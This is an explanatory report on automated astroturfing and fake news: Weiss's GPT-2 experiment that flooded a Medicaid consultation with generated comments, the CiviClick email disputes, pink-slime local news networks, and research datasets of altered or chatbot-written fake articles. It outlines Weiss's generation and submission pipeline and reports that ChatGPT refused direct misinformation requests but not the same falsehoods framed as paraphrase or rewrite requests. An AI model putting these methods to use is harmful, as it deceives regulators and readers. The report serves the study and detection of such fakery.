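If 18 million comments were fake, about 4 million were genuine. Even if all 800,000 original comments were genuine, more than 3 million other genuine comments must have been duplicates or form letters. So Weiss was right that most of the comments were fake, but wrong about how people had made them, because the typical fake comment of 2017 was a copy or near copy with a stolen or invented name on it.

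### A thousand comments from GPT-2

For his own test, Weiss chose Idaho's request to impose work requirements on some of its recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. Comments on the request had some legal weight because the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, must reject a proposal that will not advance Medicaid's objectives. Courts had already blocked similar plans in three states after officials failed to consider comments that raised this objection.

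Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. It has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. He trained it further on 18,896 real comments about earlier Medicaid proposals in 17 states. Before doing so, he removed duplicates and broke up form letters so that the model would not just reproduce them. He also replaced each state's name with Idaho, its major cities with Boise, and its governor with Brad Little, the governor of Idaho. The language model experiment therefore also depended on some old-fashioned word swapping, which left traces in the output, such as an invented commenter who claims to have been "a social worker for over 35 years in ID".

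The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001, rejecting slightly more than half as incoherent or irrelevant. Much of his work was this reading after the program had run, whereas a template's author does most of the work beforehand. He thought software could do the filtering, for example by discarding comments that lacked certain key terms. He put the cost of the whole operation at under $100, not counting the later survey.

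His program submitted the comments over four days in October 2019. After 897 comments, the website began to refuse the program's connections, but it accepted the remaining 104 from other internet addresses. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 submitted by the end of the consultation. He had put a short identifying code on each one. On the first working day after the deadline, he told CMS which comments were his and withdrew them all, and the agency supported their removal.

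The GPT-2 comments had much more substance than the FCC template. Some argued that people would lose their insurance, others that the paperwork would be too much even for people who followed the rules, or that the scheme would cost the state money without helping anyone find a job. Several of these points resembled the arguments that had succeeded in court. Some comments also included personal stories about diabetic parents and struggling patients, all of them invented.

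But Weiss had less control over the message than a template's author has. Most of the training comments opposed work requirements, as did the largest share of the generated ones, but other generated comments were neutral or supported the plan. A real campaigner would have had to remove the comments that took the wrong side. The small model's output was also sometimes incoherent. One comment mentions a daughter who was "laid off from her job one week after her termination".

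### Weiss's reader test

Weiss recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether a bot or a human had written each comment. The first six questions were a screening test, with three bot comments he had chosen because they were obviously irrelevant or incoherent and three ordinary comments written by people. Of the 198 readers who finished, 108 qualified by getting at least five right.

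Each of them then judged 20 comments from a pool of 100, half from the bot and half from other commenters. Weiss had drawn these at random from submitted comments of under 500 characters. Readers who qualified earned a dollar, plus a second dollar if they got at least 20 of all 26 questions right, which only two did.

The 108 readers were right 49.63% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 47.68% to 51.58%), about what random guessing would give. They usually answered "human", both for comments written by people (66.67%) and for comments written by the bot (68.89%).

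No reader recognized that a bot had written a comment from a supposed physician and health educator. Only 29% thought a person had written a real comment that began "[Insert Comment Here]". Weiss guessed that somebody had handed out a form letter and that people had forgotten to delete the instruction. Today, the instruction would look like text left over from a language model prompt.

This evidence doesn't fully support the title of Weiss's paper. He had thrown out the worse half of the comments he read, and he kept them short because longer ones would have given the model more chances to make errors. The readers were not officials or Medicaid specialists, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Some may not have been trying. A person who answers the screening questions at random has a 7 in 64 chance of getting five or six right, so if everyone had guessed, about 22 of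 the 198 would still have qualified. Any readers who guessed pulled the average accuracy towards 50%.

The test also included no template comments. Weiss considered most of the fake FCC comments easy to identify from their content, but Kao needed a computer to find the synonym template, and a single comment from it might well have fooled these readers too. Kao's clustering would probably show a bigger difference between the two methods than human readers would. The GPT-2 comments contained a range of arguments in vocabulary learned from real comments, so they would be less likely to form a single suspicious cluster.

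### Whether better text mattered

Fake comments did not have to be well written to get onto the record. The FCC's website accepted millions of duplicates, along with at least ten comments from "Elvis Presley", according to a Senate report that Weiss cites. A simple program was able to fill in the same form on the Medicaid website a thousand times.

The quality of fake comments matters more when officials have to respond to them. An agency can deal with a million copies of a letter by reading it once. But courts expect it to consider and answer significant comments, so a thousand different comments with relevant arguments could take up a lot of staff time. Invented experience is a particular problem, because an official might reasonably give weight to a social worker's 35 years of experience.

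It is harder to tell whether fake comments change decisions. The commissioners who voted for repeal in 2017 might have done so without any public support. In his HackerNoon article, Kao complained that the FCC's majority was disregarding public opinion because of irregularities in the record. If he was right, the fake comments on both sides did harm by giving officials an excuse to ignore the genuine ones, and crude copies would provide that excuse at least as well as well-written fakes.

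Weiss mostly proposed checks on the sender. He recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and suggested requiring commenters to enter a code sent to their email address or phone. The code would have inconvenienced the lead generators of 2017, who would have needed an inbox or phone number for every name they used. Weiss conceded that a well-funded campaign could obtain those in bulk, though doing so would leave a trail for investigators.

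### Disputes over AI-assisted comments since 2025

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, rejected rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The board voted seven to five after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and a partner in a lobbying firm that works for the local gas utility's parent company, had hired CiviClick. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

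Despite the headline, the reporters could not establish whether or how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the company used any AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district's staff found the emails suspicious after examining their language and metadata, but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

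The better evidence of fakery is about who sent the emails. Several came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about theirs. Five replies are enough to show that something went wrong, but too few to show how often. Even if they were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

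The story has grown in the retelling. A legislative analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), quotes a letter from associations of local governments that presents the use of AI as a fact and turns the three people into "many". In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.)

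The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had some influence, and Klink said in a sponsored article, which is a kind of advertisement, that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". But by Klink's own account, almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.

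People have made similar complaints elsewhere, and officials or reporters discovered some of these cases by contacting the supposed authors. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, from a campaign that involved CiviClick, and found that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that came from a campaign run by Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the air regulator there on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the Council's campaign, but the Council did not answer questions about what the money was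 for.

The complaints continued through 2026. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. In October, researchers reported large-scale bot interference in a consultation on disposable vapes. They called it the first documented case in a formal public health consultation (Sarwar, *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, 2026).

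AI can also write comments that express people's real opinions. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for possible grounds for objection and drafts letters for residents who want to stop a development. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, sees a problem even with sincere comments like these, because the effort of writing to an official used to show roughly how much people cared, and AI can reduce that effort to nothing.

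Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, would establish that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" for purposes such as commenting at public meetings. The state Senate passed it 38–0, and it reached an Assembly committee in June 2026. The committee proposed amendments to protect people who use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send an abnormal number. Another amendment would make it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials had no clear way to tell which comments came from AI, and might have to question members of the public or might wrongly dismiss their comments.

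The bill would let agencies use the verification tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. But the committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they would not help with an email. The proposed offence also requires the use of AI, which the bill defines as a system that can infer from its input how to produce an output. A mail merge that fills in synonyms and stolen names does not infer anything, so the FCC template would probably fall outside the definition. The CiviClick emails would probably fall outside it too, if Clevinger's denial is true.

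## Automated local news sites, before and after language models

The program behind the 2017 FCC comments apparently chose its synonyms more or less at random. News organisations use a related method called data-to-text generation, in which the wording depends on a table of real figures. It suits match reports and articles about company earnings because these stories need the same few kinds of numbers each time.

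### From a table to a story

Suppose a news site publishes a weekly story about gas prices in Oakford. The program receives one row of a table:

| Town | This week | Last week | State average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakford | $3.42 | $3.17 | $3.29 |

First it calculates what the story needs but the table lacks. The price has gone up by 25 cents, which is 0.25/3.17, or 7.9%, and it is 13 cents above the state average. Next the program chooses a template. An editor might have written one for ordinary weeks and another for weeks when the price reaches its highest point of the year. The program then fills in the figures and picks the verb by rule:

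```
change above 5%              → jumped
change from 0.5% to 5%       → rose
change within 0.5% of zero   → barely moved
change from −5% to −0.5%     → fell
change below −5%             → plunged
```

The result is "Gas prices in Oakford jumped 7.9% this week to $3.42 a gallon, 13 cents above the state average."

One row of the table determines everything in a story, so the words fit the numbers and each other, unlike in the headlines about painted benches, where any verb could go with any town. The number of stories grows with the table rather than with the lists of synonyms, so a table of 500 towns yields 500 stories a week. All of them are true if the table and the rules are correct. A story can include the reason a price went up only if someone adds a column for it.

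*Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) notes that by 2019 Bloomberg was using a system called Cyborg to automate nearly a third of its articles. The Associated Press, The Washington Post and The Los Angeles Times used similar services for subjects from minor league baseball to earthquakes. These are established publishers with newsrooms, so readers know where to report errors such as a wrong score.

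### Local papers without a local newsroom

The same technique can make a political operation look like a local paper. In October 2019 the Lansing State Journal reported that about three dozen local news sites had appeared in Michigan, all owned by an organisation called Metric Media. Priyanjana Bengani, a researcher at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, then traced a wider network of at least 450 sites, which she described in *Hundreds of 'pink slime' local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019). Metric Media had set up 189 of them in ten states within the previous year, with names such as East Michigan News and Hickory Sun.

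Over two weeks, Bengani collected more than 15,000 different stories from the 189 sites. About a hundred, or less than 1%, had a human reporter's byline. The rest credited automated services or press releases, and she did not count the two separately, so the exact share of automated stories is unknown. Many stories ran on several sites, so the total including copies was over 50,000, or about 19 per site per day.

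Many of the automated stories used data from federal bodies such as the Census Bureau and the Department of Education, and others used gas prices from the company GasBuddy. Most of the figures were therefore probably right, although Bengani did not check them. The sites misled readers by giving the impression that somebody in Hickory was reporting the news. Among the stories about house prices and cheap gas, they ran political ones, including several that quoted only Republican officials, who called the impeachment of President Trump a witch hunt.

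The choice of data table could also carry a political message. Sites in Michigan and at least four other states published stories on voter fraud, and the Michigan stories used data from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Such stories can report every number accurately and still make readers think fraud is more common than it is, especially if none of them gives the number of valid votes.

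Bengani linked many of the sites to Brian Timpone, a businessman who had told an interviewer, "I'm a biased guy. I'm a Republican." His earlier company, Journatic, produced cheap local stories for newspapers until a scandal over plagiarism, invented quotations and false bylines in 2012. Journatic gave rise to the term "pink slime journalism", after a cheap processed beef filler. The company became Locality Labs in 2013, and that name appeared in many of the sites' privacy policies. Timpone told Bengani that Locality Labs turned public records into news for major media companies and start-ups.

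### How Bengani connected the sites

The sites gave few signs of common ownership, so Bengani looked at the technology behind them. She started with a site from the Lansing State Journal's report and saw that many of its stories came from Michigan Business Daily. All the other states had a "business daily" too. She entered the Rhode Island one into a search tool for tracking codes, which are identifiers that website owners install to measure their traffic. One code appeared on 138 sites. Unrelated publishers have little reason to share a code, since it gives its owner information about a site's visitors.

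One of the 138 sites was a property site, and its registration record led her to others that Timpone had registered. She then looked up which servers hosted the 138 sites and what else was on those servers, checked the new sites for tracking codes, and repeated the process.

A shared server is weaker evidence than a shared code. Bengani looked up one site hosted by Squarespace and one by Wix, two popular website builders, and found more than five million other web addresses on each server. She therefore confirmed the matches by hand and compared page designs and bylines. Some bylines alone revealed a connection, because sites in supposedly separate networks credited their stories to the same "Local Labs News Service".

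### Money, readers and imitators

The network grew quickly, to more than a thousand sites by August 2020, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Investigating local partisan shadow news*. In a later election cycle, three political action committees, which raise and spend money on campaigns, paid it at least $1.6 million, and its local sites ran articles promoting candidates the committees supported. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* calls this an extremely small sum in an election expected to cost over $9 billion.

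The sites may not have had many readers. Metric Media's foundation advertised "over 3 million monthly page views" for more than 900 sites. If both figures are right, the average site got around 3,300 views a month, or about 110 a day, while publishing some 19 stories. But the automated stories could be useful even if hardly anyone read them, because they made a site look busy. Bengani observed that some of the older sites had reached the first page of Google's results, just below official government pages. In *Pink Slime*, Bengani and Brown describe false stories that began on such sites, spread through several conservative outlets and ended up in candidates' campaign material.

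Democrats have also run political sites that look like local news. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) describes at least 51 sites with local names, such as the Mile High Sentinel, and candidates who cited them in advertising as if they were independent news. The practice has continued since language models arrived. According to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026), the California Courier has links to a conservative group and does not disclose its owner on its website, although it states on Facebook that "Our mission is transparency".

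In 2024 fake local news sites outnumbered the websites of American newspapers, according to researchers cited by Daily Tribune (2024). Daily Tribune attributed the fake sites largely to cheap AI tools, but AI can't be the whole explanation, because Timpone's network had already passed a thousand sites two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Measuring the change after ChatGPT

With a language model, an operator can produce an article about vaccines or a singer's love life without finding a data source or writing any rules, and can ask for it in French as easily as in English. A template's author would have to rewrite the sentences for each language, and sometimes the rules as well, for example to make French adjectives agree with their nouns.

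To measure how much news sites were using such tools, Hanley and Durumeric collected 15.46 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and May 2023. The articles came from 2,015 sites that earlier researchers and a media-rating site had classed as reliable and 1,059 they had classed as unreliable. ChatGPT came out during this period, on 30 November 2022.

The two researchers trained a detector on human-written articles and on the output of 19 language models. Because people often edit or reword machine text, the training data also included versions that another program had partly rewritten. The researchers counted an article as machine-written only if the detector put the probability of that above 0.98. At this setting, it wrongly flagged 1% of a collection of human-written articles from 2015.

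| Sites | Average share flagged, January 2022 | Average share flagged, May 2023 | Jump after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.88% | 1.39% | 0.04 percentage points (not statistically significant) |
| Unreliable | 0.39% | 2.22% | 0.50 percentage points |

The jump, meaning the rise above the earlier trend, was largest on the least visited sites, at 1.68 points for unreliable sites and 0.79 for reliable ones. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT being the cause, but Hanley and Durumeric caution that their analysis cannot prove it.

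The levels in the table are hard to interpret, because they are close to the detector's error rate. If *t* is the true share of machine-written articles, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of human articles that it wrongly flags, the flagged share is

$$p = r\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

With *f* at 1%, a site with no machine-written articles at all would still show a share of 1%. But if *r* and *f* stay the same over time, most of this problem disappears when you compare two dates:

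$$t_2 - t_1 = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{r - f}$$

The detector caught about 97% of machine-written articles in its main tests but only 64% of real articles that ChatGPT had reworded. The observed rise of 1.83 percentage points on unreliable sites therefore corresponds to a true rise of between 1.9 and 2.9 points. The increase looks real, but even in May 2023 only a few percent of the articles on these sites appear to have been machine-generated.

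Some of the flagged articles probably came from older software. Hanley and Durumeric counted any largely automated article as machine-written, and one of their examples is a routine Reuters paragraph about share prices. In January 2022, OpenSecrets, which publishes data on money in American politics, had the highest share of flagged articles, at 42.5%. Its articles may have been automated, or the detector may have mistaken formulaic writing about figures for machine text.

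Hanley and Durumeric also searched for remarks typical of ChatGPT, such as "as an AI language model", and found them in 570 articles. The rate rose from practically none at the start of 2022 to nearly six articles a day by the end of April 2023. Many were presumably prompt leaks, but the search would also have caught journalists quoting the chatbot in articles about it. Forbes and the Daily Mail had the most such articles.

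On reliable sites, business was the most common topic of the flagged articles, as you would expect from software that reports on markets. On unreliable sites, the flagged articles covered world affairs, American politics and entertainment, and had twice the odds of being about health as the other articles. Hanley and Durumeric did not check whether the articles were true.

### Counting the new sites

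Because Hanley and Durumeric worked from existing lists, they missed most sites started after ChatGPT's release. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has been counting those. It found the first ones in spring 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By June, NewsGuard (2023) had listed 150. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues put the March 2026 total at 3,006 sites in 16 languages in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*.

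A site must meet four criteria to get onto the list. There must be clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of its content, and strong evidence that this content is published without significant human oversight. The site must look as though people write it, and it must not clearly disclose its use of AI. The criteria don't include publishing false stories, so a site could qualify even if all its articles were accurate, much as a Metric Media site could mislead readers with correct gas prices.

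Some of the growth may reflect better searching, since NewsGuard now uses a detector from Pangram Labs to find candidates, which its analysts then review. NewsGuard estimated that 300 to 500 new sites were appearing each month. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the list had reached 3,749 sites by July 2026. That is an increase of fewer than 200 a month since March, so either the growth had slowed or the list was missing new sites.

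A much larger count comes from Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist at the technology news site Next. He had found 4,000 sites, mostly in French, when he spoke to Press Gazette for *French journalist who uncovered 4,000 fake AI news websites*. By July 2026 Next's list had grown to nearly 15,000, according to GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). French is unlikely to have four times as many of these sites as NewsGuard's 16 languages combined, so NewsGuard's total is probably far too low.

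Manach doesn't trust automatic detectors, which he thinks produce too many false positives and false negatives. Like Bengani, he looks mostly at evidence outside the text. He checks whether the named journalists exist, how many articles they publish and at what hours, who registered the site, and which other sites use the same advertising code. He told Jordaan that fewer than 300 publishers, most of them one-person or very small businesses, had launched more than three quarters of the sites.

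### Advertising money and invented stories

Most of the sites Manach has found exist to make money from advertising. Others carry propaganda, including the imitation French news sites of 2025 and 2026 and DC Weekly, which switched from copying articles to rewriting them with GPT-3. The commercial operators mainly want a place in Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Two of them earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site, according to Manach. He thinks Google's software counted the time people spent on a deceptive article as a sign that they liked it, when they were examining it and writing complaints.

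The French sites reach far more people than Metric Media's did. In April 2026, 23 million people, nearly 40% of the French population, visited at least one of the 232 sites that GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next were tracking. The previous October, 15.7 million had. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google. But these totals include people who visited only once in the month, and visitors viewed only a third as many pages as they did on traditional news sites.

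The advertising business around such sites has also grown. Pages of low-quality AI content sent 184 million ad requests in January 2026 and 834 million in September, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Some operators now buy existing news sites instead of inventing new ones. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling sites and filled them with AI-written text, then stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after an investigation by Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*.

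Language models also introduced a new kind of error. Errors in a data-to-text program come from a bad figure or a bad rule, and an editor who corrects it fixes every story at once. A language model can invent an event, a cause or a quotation, and may invent something different in the next article. Even an established publisher, the technology site CNET, published AI-written articles that contained many factual errors.

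In France, Manach found a search-ranking specialist who was publishing thousands of articles a day. Some falsely accused hypermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat, or rotten food washed in bleach. Manach said the AI had made up the headlines. With a template, someone would have had to think of the claim about carcinogenic meat and type it in. Here the operator may not even have known about the accusation, which named a real shop, before it was published. Manach has also seen human journalists repeat made-up stories from AI-written sites.

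## Altering real articles: from word-swapping rules to language models

Training a detector for stories like the French meat hoaxes would require thousands of false articles. Collecting them is slow because someone has to check every claim and false articles often disappear soon after they go online, as Huang, McKeown and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*. Many researchers have therefore made their own by altering real articles, at first by hand or with rules and later with language models.

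### Five edits to one paragraph

Here is an invented news item:

> Oakford council voted on Tuesday to paint its 40 park benches purple. Shopkeeper Tom Reed criticised Mayor Lena Hart for wasting money. Hart said her plan would brighten the park. Work starts on Monday and will cost $2,000, or $50 a bench.

A program can spoil it with a single change:

| Edit | Altered sentence | Clash with the rest |
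|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | Shopkeeper Tom Reed criticised Mayor Ruth Lund for wasting money. | The next sentence mentions "Hart", whom nobody has introduced. |
| Change a number | Oakford council voted on Tuesday to paint its 400 park benches purple. | At $2,000 in total, each bench would cost $5, not $50. |
| Add a negation | Oakford council voted on Tuesday not to paint its 40 park benches purple. | Work still starts on Monday. |
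| Exchange subject and object | Mayor Lena Hart criticised shopkeeper Tom Reed for wasting money. | The plan that costs money is Hart's own. |
| Shuffle the words | Tuesday its benches voted to park 40 purple council on paint Oakford. | The sentence no longer makes a claim. |

These rules change each sentence separately, much as a template program fills each slot separately. A careful reader can spot the resulting contradictions, though few would check the arithmetic by dividing $2,000 by 400. A rule that replaced "Hart" everywhere would make the text consistent, and only someone who knew the name of Oakford's mayor could tell that it was false.

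### How detectors handled the edits

Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) made edits like these by hand in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. They tested them on Fakebox, a detector that scores how closely an article's writing resembles real news. Scores range from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.6 counts as impartial and anything below 0.4 as biased.

Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered its score by only 0.0073. Exchanging subject and object, so that a gangster shot a policeman instead of the other way round, left the score unchanged, because the article still contained the same words the same number of times. This edit would not have changed Kao's averages of word vectors either. Mixing two unrelated real articles, which had scored 0.72 and 0.77, produced an article that scored 0.86.

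These single examples don't show how often such edits succeed, and Fakebox was a weak detector even on unaltered articles. Out of 6,335, it classified 53% correctly and 32% incorrectly, and was unsure about the rest. It labelled more of the real articles biased than impartial, and the ones it got wrong often contained words such as "terror" and "Trump".

Bhat and Parthasarathy (2020) automated the edits in *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?*. They applied each rule to 2,000 real articles that two detectors had both classified correctly. One detector came from the Grover project and the other was built to recognise text from GPT-2. The table gives the share of altered articles that each detector flagged as fake. The rules could alter any sentence, except in the last row, where sentences from a fake article replaced 75% of the original ones.

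| Edit | Grover's detector | GPT-2 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 0% | 6.1% |
| Exchange subject and object | 18.4% | 0% |
| Replace names | 8.7% | 67.8% |
| Change numbers | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Mix in sentences from a fake article | 83.1% | 40.4% |

Many of the edits were obvious. One changed a headline about 10 possible instances of obstruction of justice by Donald Trump to say 67,497. Another changed "A New Jersey bus driver" to "Pribbernow, New Kilgore bus driver", a clumsy substitution like "all Ghana nationals" in the visa hoax.

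The detectors scored low because they had learned to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text, and a newspaper article with altered numbers is still human-written. Grover's detector did well only in the last row, where the added sentences came from machine-written articles, because it could detect where sentences came from but not whether they were true.

Machine-written articles were also easy to disguise. Bhat and Parthasarathy made harmless changes to them, such as splitting long sentences and removing some uses of "the". After the heaviest editing, Grover's detector recognised only 6% of the articles as machine-written, and the GPT-2 detector about 1%.

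Honest writers also use language models. Schuster and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that a detector of machine-generated text might not be able to tell a malicious author from a legitimate one if both use the same model.

### PropaNews: replacing one important sentence

Huang and colleagues began by reading about 40 false articles from untrustworthy sites. In more than 55% of them, all but one or two of the claims were true. About a third used propaganda techniques, such as emotional language, to make the false claims more convincing. The team built its dataset, PropaNews, to imitate both features.

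Their program first finds the sentence that would matter most in a summary of a real article. It deletes that sentence, and the language model BART writes a replacement that fits the text before and after it. In the Oakford item, the program would probably delete the first sentence.

A new sentence is not necessarily a false one. BART might write "The council has chosen a new colour for its benches", which the original sentence already implies. Another program therefore estimates the probability that the original sentence, *y*\*, implies the replacement, *y*. The lower that probability, the higher the reward:

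$$r(y) = -P(y^* \text{ implies } y)$$

During training, BART produces two replacements for each gap. It draws *y*′ at random from its probabilities, and builds *y*″ by always taking the most likely next word. Training then reduces the quantity

$$L = -\big(r(y') - r(y'')\big)\sum_{t} \log P(y'_t \mid y'_1, \ldots, y'_{t-1}, \text{article})$$

Suppose the original implies *y*′ with probability 0.1 and *y*″ with probability 0.6. The difference in reward is −0.1 − (−0.6) = 0.5, so training makes *y*′ more likely. If the two probabilities were swapped, training would make *y*′ less likely. With this training, the share of replacements that the original already implied fell from 7.8% to 3.2%, and a final filter removed the rest.

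A sentence that passes this check could still be true by chance. The Oakford article does not imply that the council also banned dogs from the park, but the council may have done so. About 400 online workers therefore searched trustworthy news sources for evidence, and the researchers kept only the sentences that the workers judged inaccurate.

The program also added a little propaganda to some of the articles. To make a false appeal to authority, it used a template consisting of an expert's name, the words "confirmed that" and an opening quotation mark, and BART wrote the quotation. Another version of BART inserted emotional words, such as "deadly" before "clashes".

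The finished dataset has 2,256 articles, half of them real. Huang and colleagues trained detectors on it and tested them on human-written articles that the fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes had examined. They measured how often a detector gave a random false article a higher fake score than a random true one, so guessing would get 50%. One detector scored 65% on the PolitiFact articles and 53% on the Snopes ones. The same detector scored 58% and 48% when trained on articles that Grover wrote in full.

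Training the detectors on articles with one changed sentence therefore worked better than training them on wholly invented articles, but 53% is still close to guessing. Performance stopped improving once the training set was about five times as large. The researchers concluded that a clear gap remained between their fakes and human-written ones.

### LLMFake: the same falsehood in different words

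Chatbots made rewriting a whole article as easy as rewriting a sentence. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) describe LLMFake, a dataset of false texts from ChatGPT and several open models. Some texts contain errors the models made without being told to deceive, and others are false stories the researchers requested. The most useful comparison uses false articles written by people. The researchers had a model paraphrase these articles, rewrite them to be more convincing, or write new ones from their opening sentences.

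Ten people recruited online then labelled items as factual or not, as did GPT-4, acting as a detector. The table gives the share of false items that they labelled as false. The people saw only versions of the political articles.

| Version | People, political news | GPT-4, political news | GPT-4, celebrity news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 40.7% | 48.6% | 3.8% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4% | 41.7% | 4.6% |
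| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 24.2% | 34.8% | 5.3% |
| Written by ChatGPT from opening sentences | 21.4% | 22.0% | 5.1% |

On political news, the ChatGPT versions were harder for both people and detectors to spot. People's detection rate fell only slightly after paraphrasing, but the drops were large and statistically significant when ChatGPT rewrote articles or wrote them from a few opening sentences. Chen and Shu attribute the difference to style, since the claims stayed largely the same. That explanation is strongest for the rewritten articles, because an article written from a few opening sentences can leave out details that would have made the original look suspicious.

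The pattern did not hold everywhere. GPT-4 missed nearly all the false celebrity stories, whether people or ChatGPT had written them, but it did slightly better on ChatGPT's versions. Llama 2, a small open model, recognised 20% of the human-written falsehoods about Covid-19 but 35% of those ChatGPT had written from opening sentences.

The human test also had only ten participants, who each judged several hundred items. All the items were false, so the results do not show whether participants would have believed true articles more often. Someone who found every well-written text believable would produce the same pattern.

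ChatGPT's safeguards did little to block the most effective methods. The model refused at least 90% of requests that simply asked for misinformation, but none of the requests to paraphrase, rewrite or extend an existing text. Those requests looked like ordinary editing, and nothing in them indicated that the text was false unless the model recognised the claim.

### MegaFake and the meaning of "fake"

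Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) worked on a much larger scale. Their *MegaFake* dataset contains 63,967 machine-written items based on GossipCop, a collection of true and false celebrity stories. The fakes are of four kinds: articles rewritten in a different style, articles with altered facts, blends of a true and a false article, and stories written from a headline alone. The legitimate items are polished or summarised versions of true articles.

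Many of the articles labeled fake in the dataset may contain nothing false. The style category includes true articles that a model was told to rewrite in an emotional or sensational tone without changing the content. Judging by the dataset's counts, there are 11,945 of these, about a quarter of all the "fakes". A detector trained on them will learn to treat sensational writing as a sign of falsehood, which was one of Fakebox's weaknesses.

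After training on some *MegaFake* items, the best classifier labeled 92% of the others correctly. Labeling every item "fake" would have scored 72%. When the researchers trained classifiers on *MegaFake* and tested them on human-written GossipCop articles, or the reverse, the reported accuracy fell below 50%.

The figures for the *MegaFake*-to-GossipCop test are doubtful, however. For all six specialised text classifiers, the last three digits match the same classifier's result when it was both trained and tested on GossipCop. One classifier has 0.8872 in one table and 0.4872 in the other, and another has 0.8226 and 0.4226. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error. The PropaNews results are better evidence that detectors trained on machine-written fakes have difficulty detecting human-written ones.

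### A competition to write fake news

Researchers who generate fakes automatically have to guess how a real forger would use a chatbot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead recruited people to write fake news with language models, for a competition described in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*. In spring 2024, 110 participants from Penn State University wrote 252 stories, for prizes of up to $500. The participants also had to explain how they made each story and why it was false.

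Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, nine fake and nine real, without using the internet. Three people judged each fake. The researchers also gave the stories to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

People and GPT-4o each recognised about 60% of the fakes. On real stories, GPT-4o was 68% more successful than people. Since it can't have scored above 100%, people got at most about 60% of the real stories right. The people knew that some stories were fake and tended to answer "fake" when in doubt, so their score on the fakes partly reflects general suspicion.

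GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the real stories, because its training data could have included reports of the same events. The organisers deliberately chose unusual real stories, which probably made the task harder for people than ordinary news would have.

Nearly half of the fakes (46%) began with a false statement that the participant asked the model to turn into a story. Only 12% began with true facts that the participant wanted distorted. Many participants then asked for style changes, invented quotations from experts or had the model revise the story several times.

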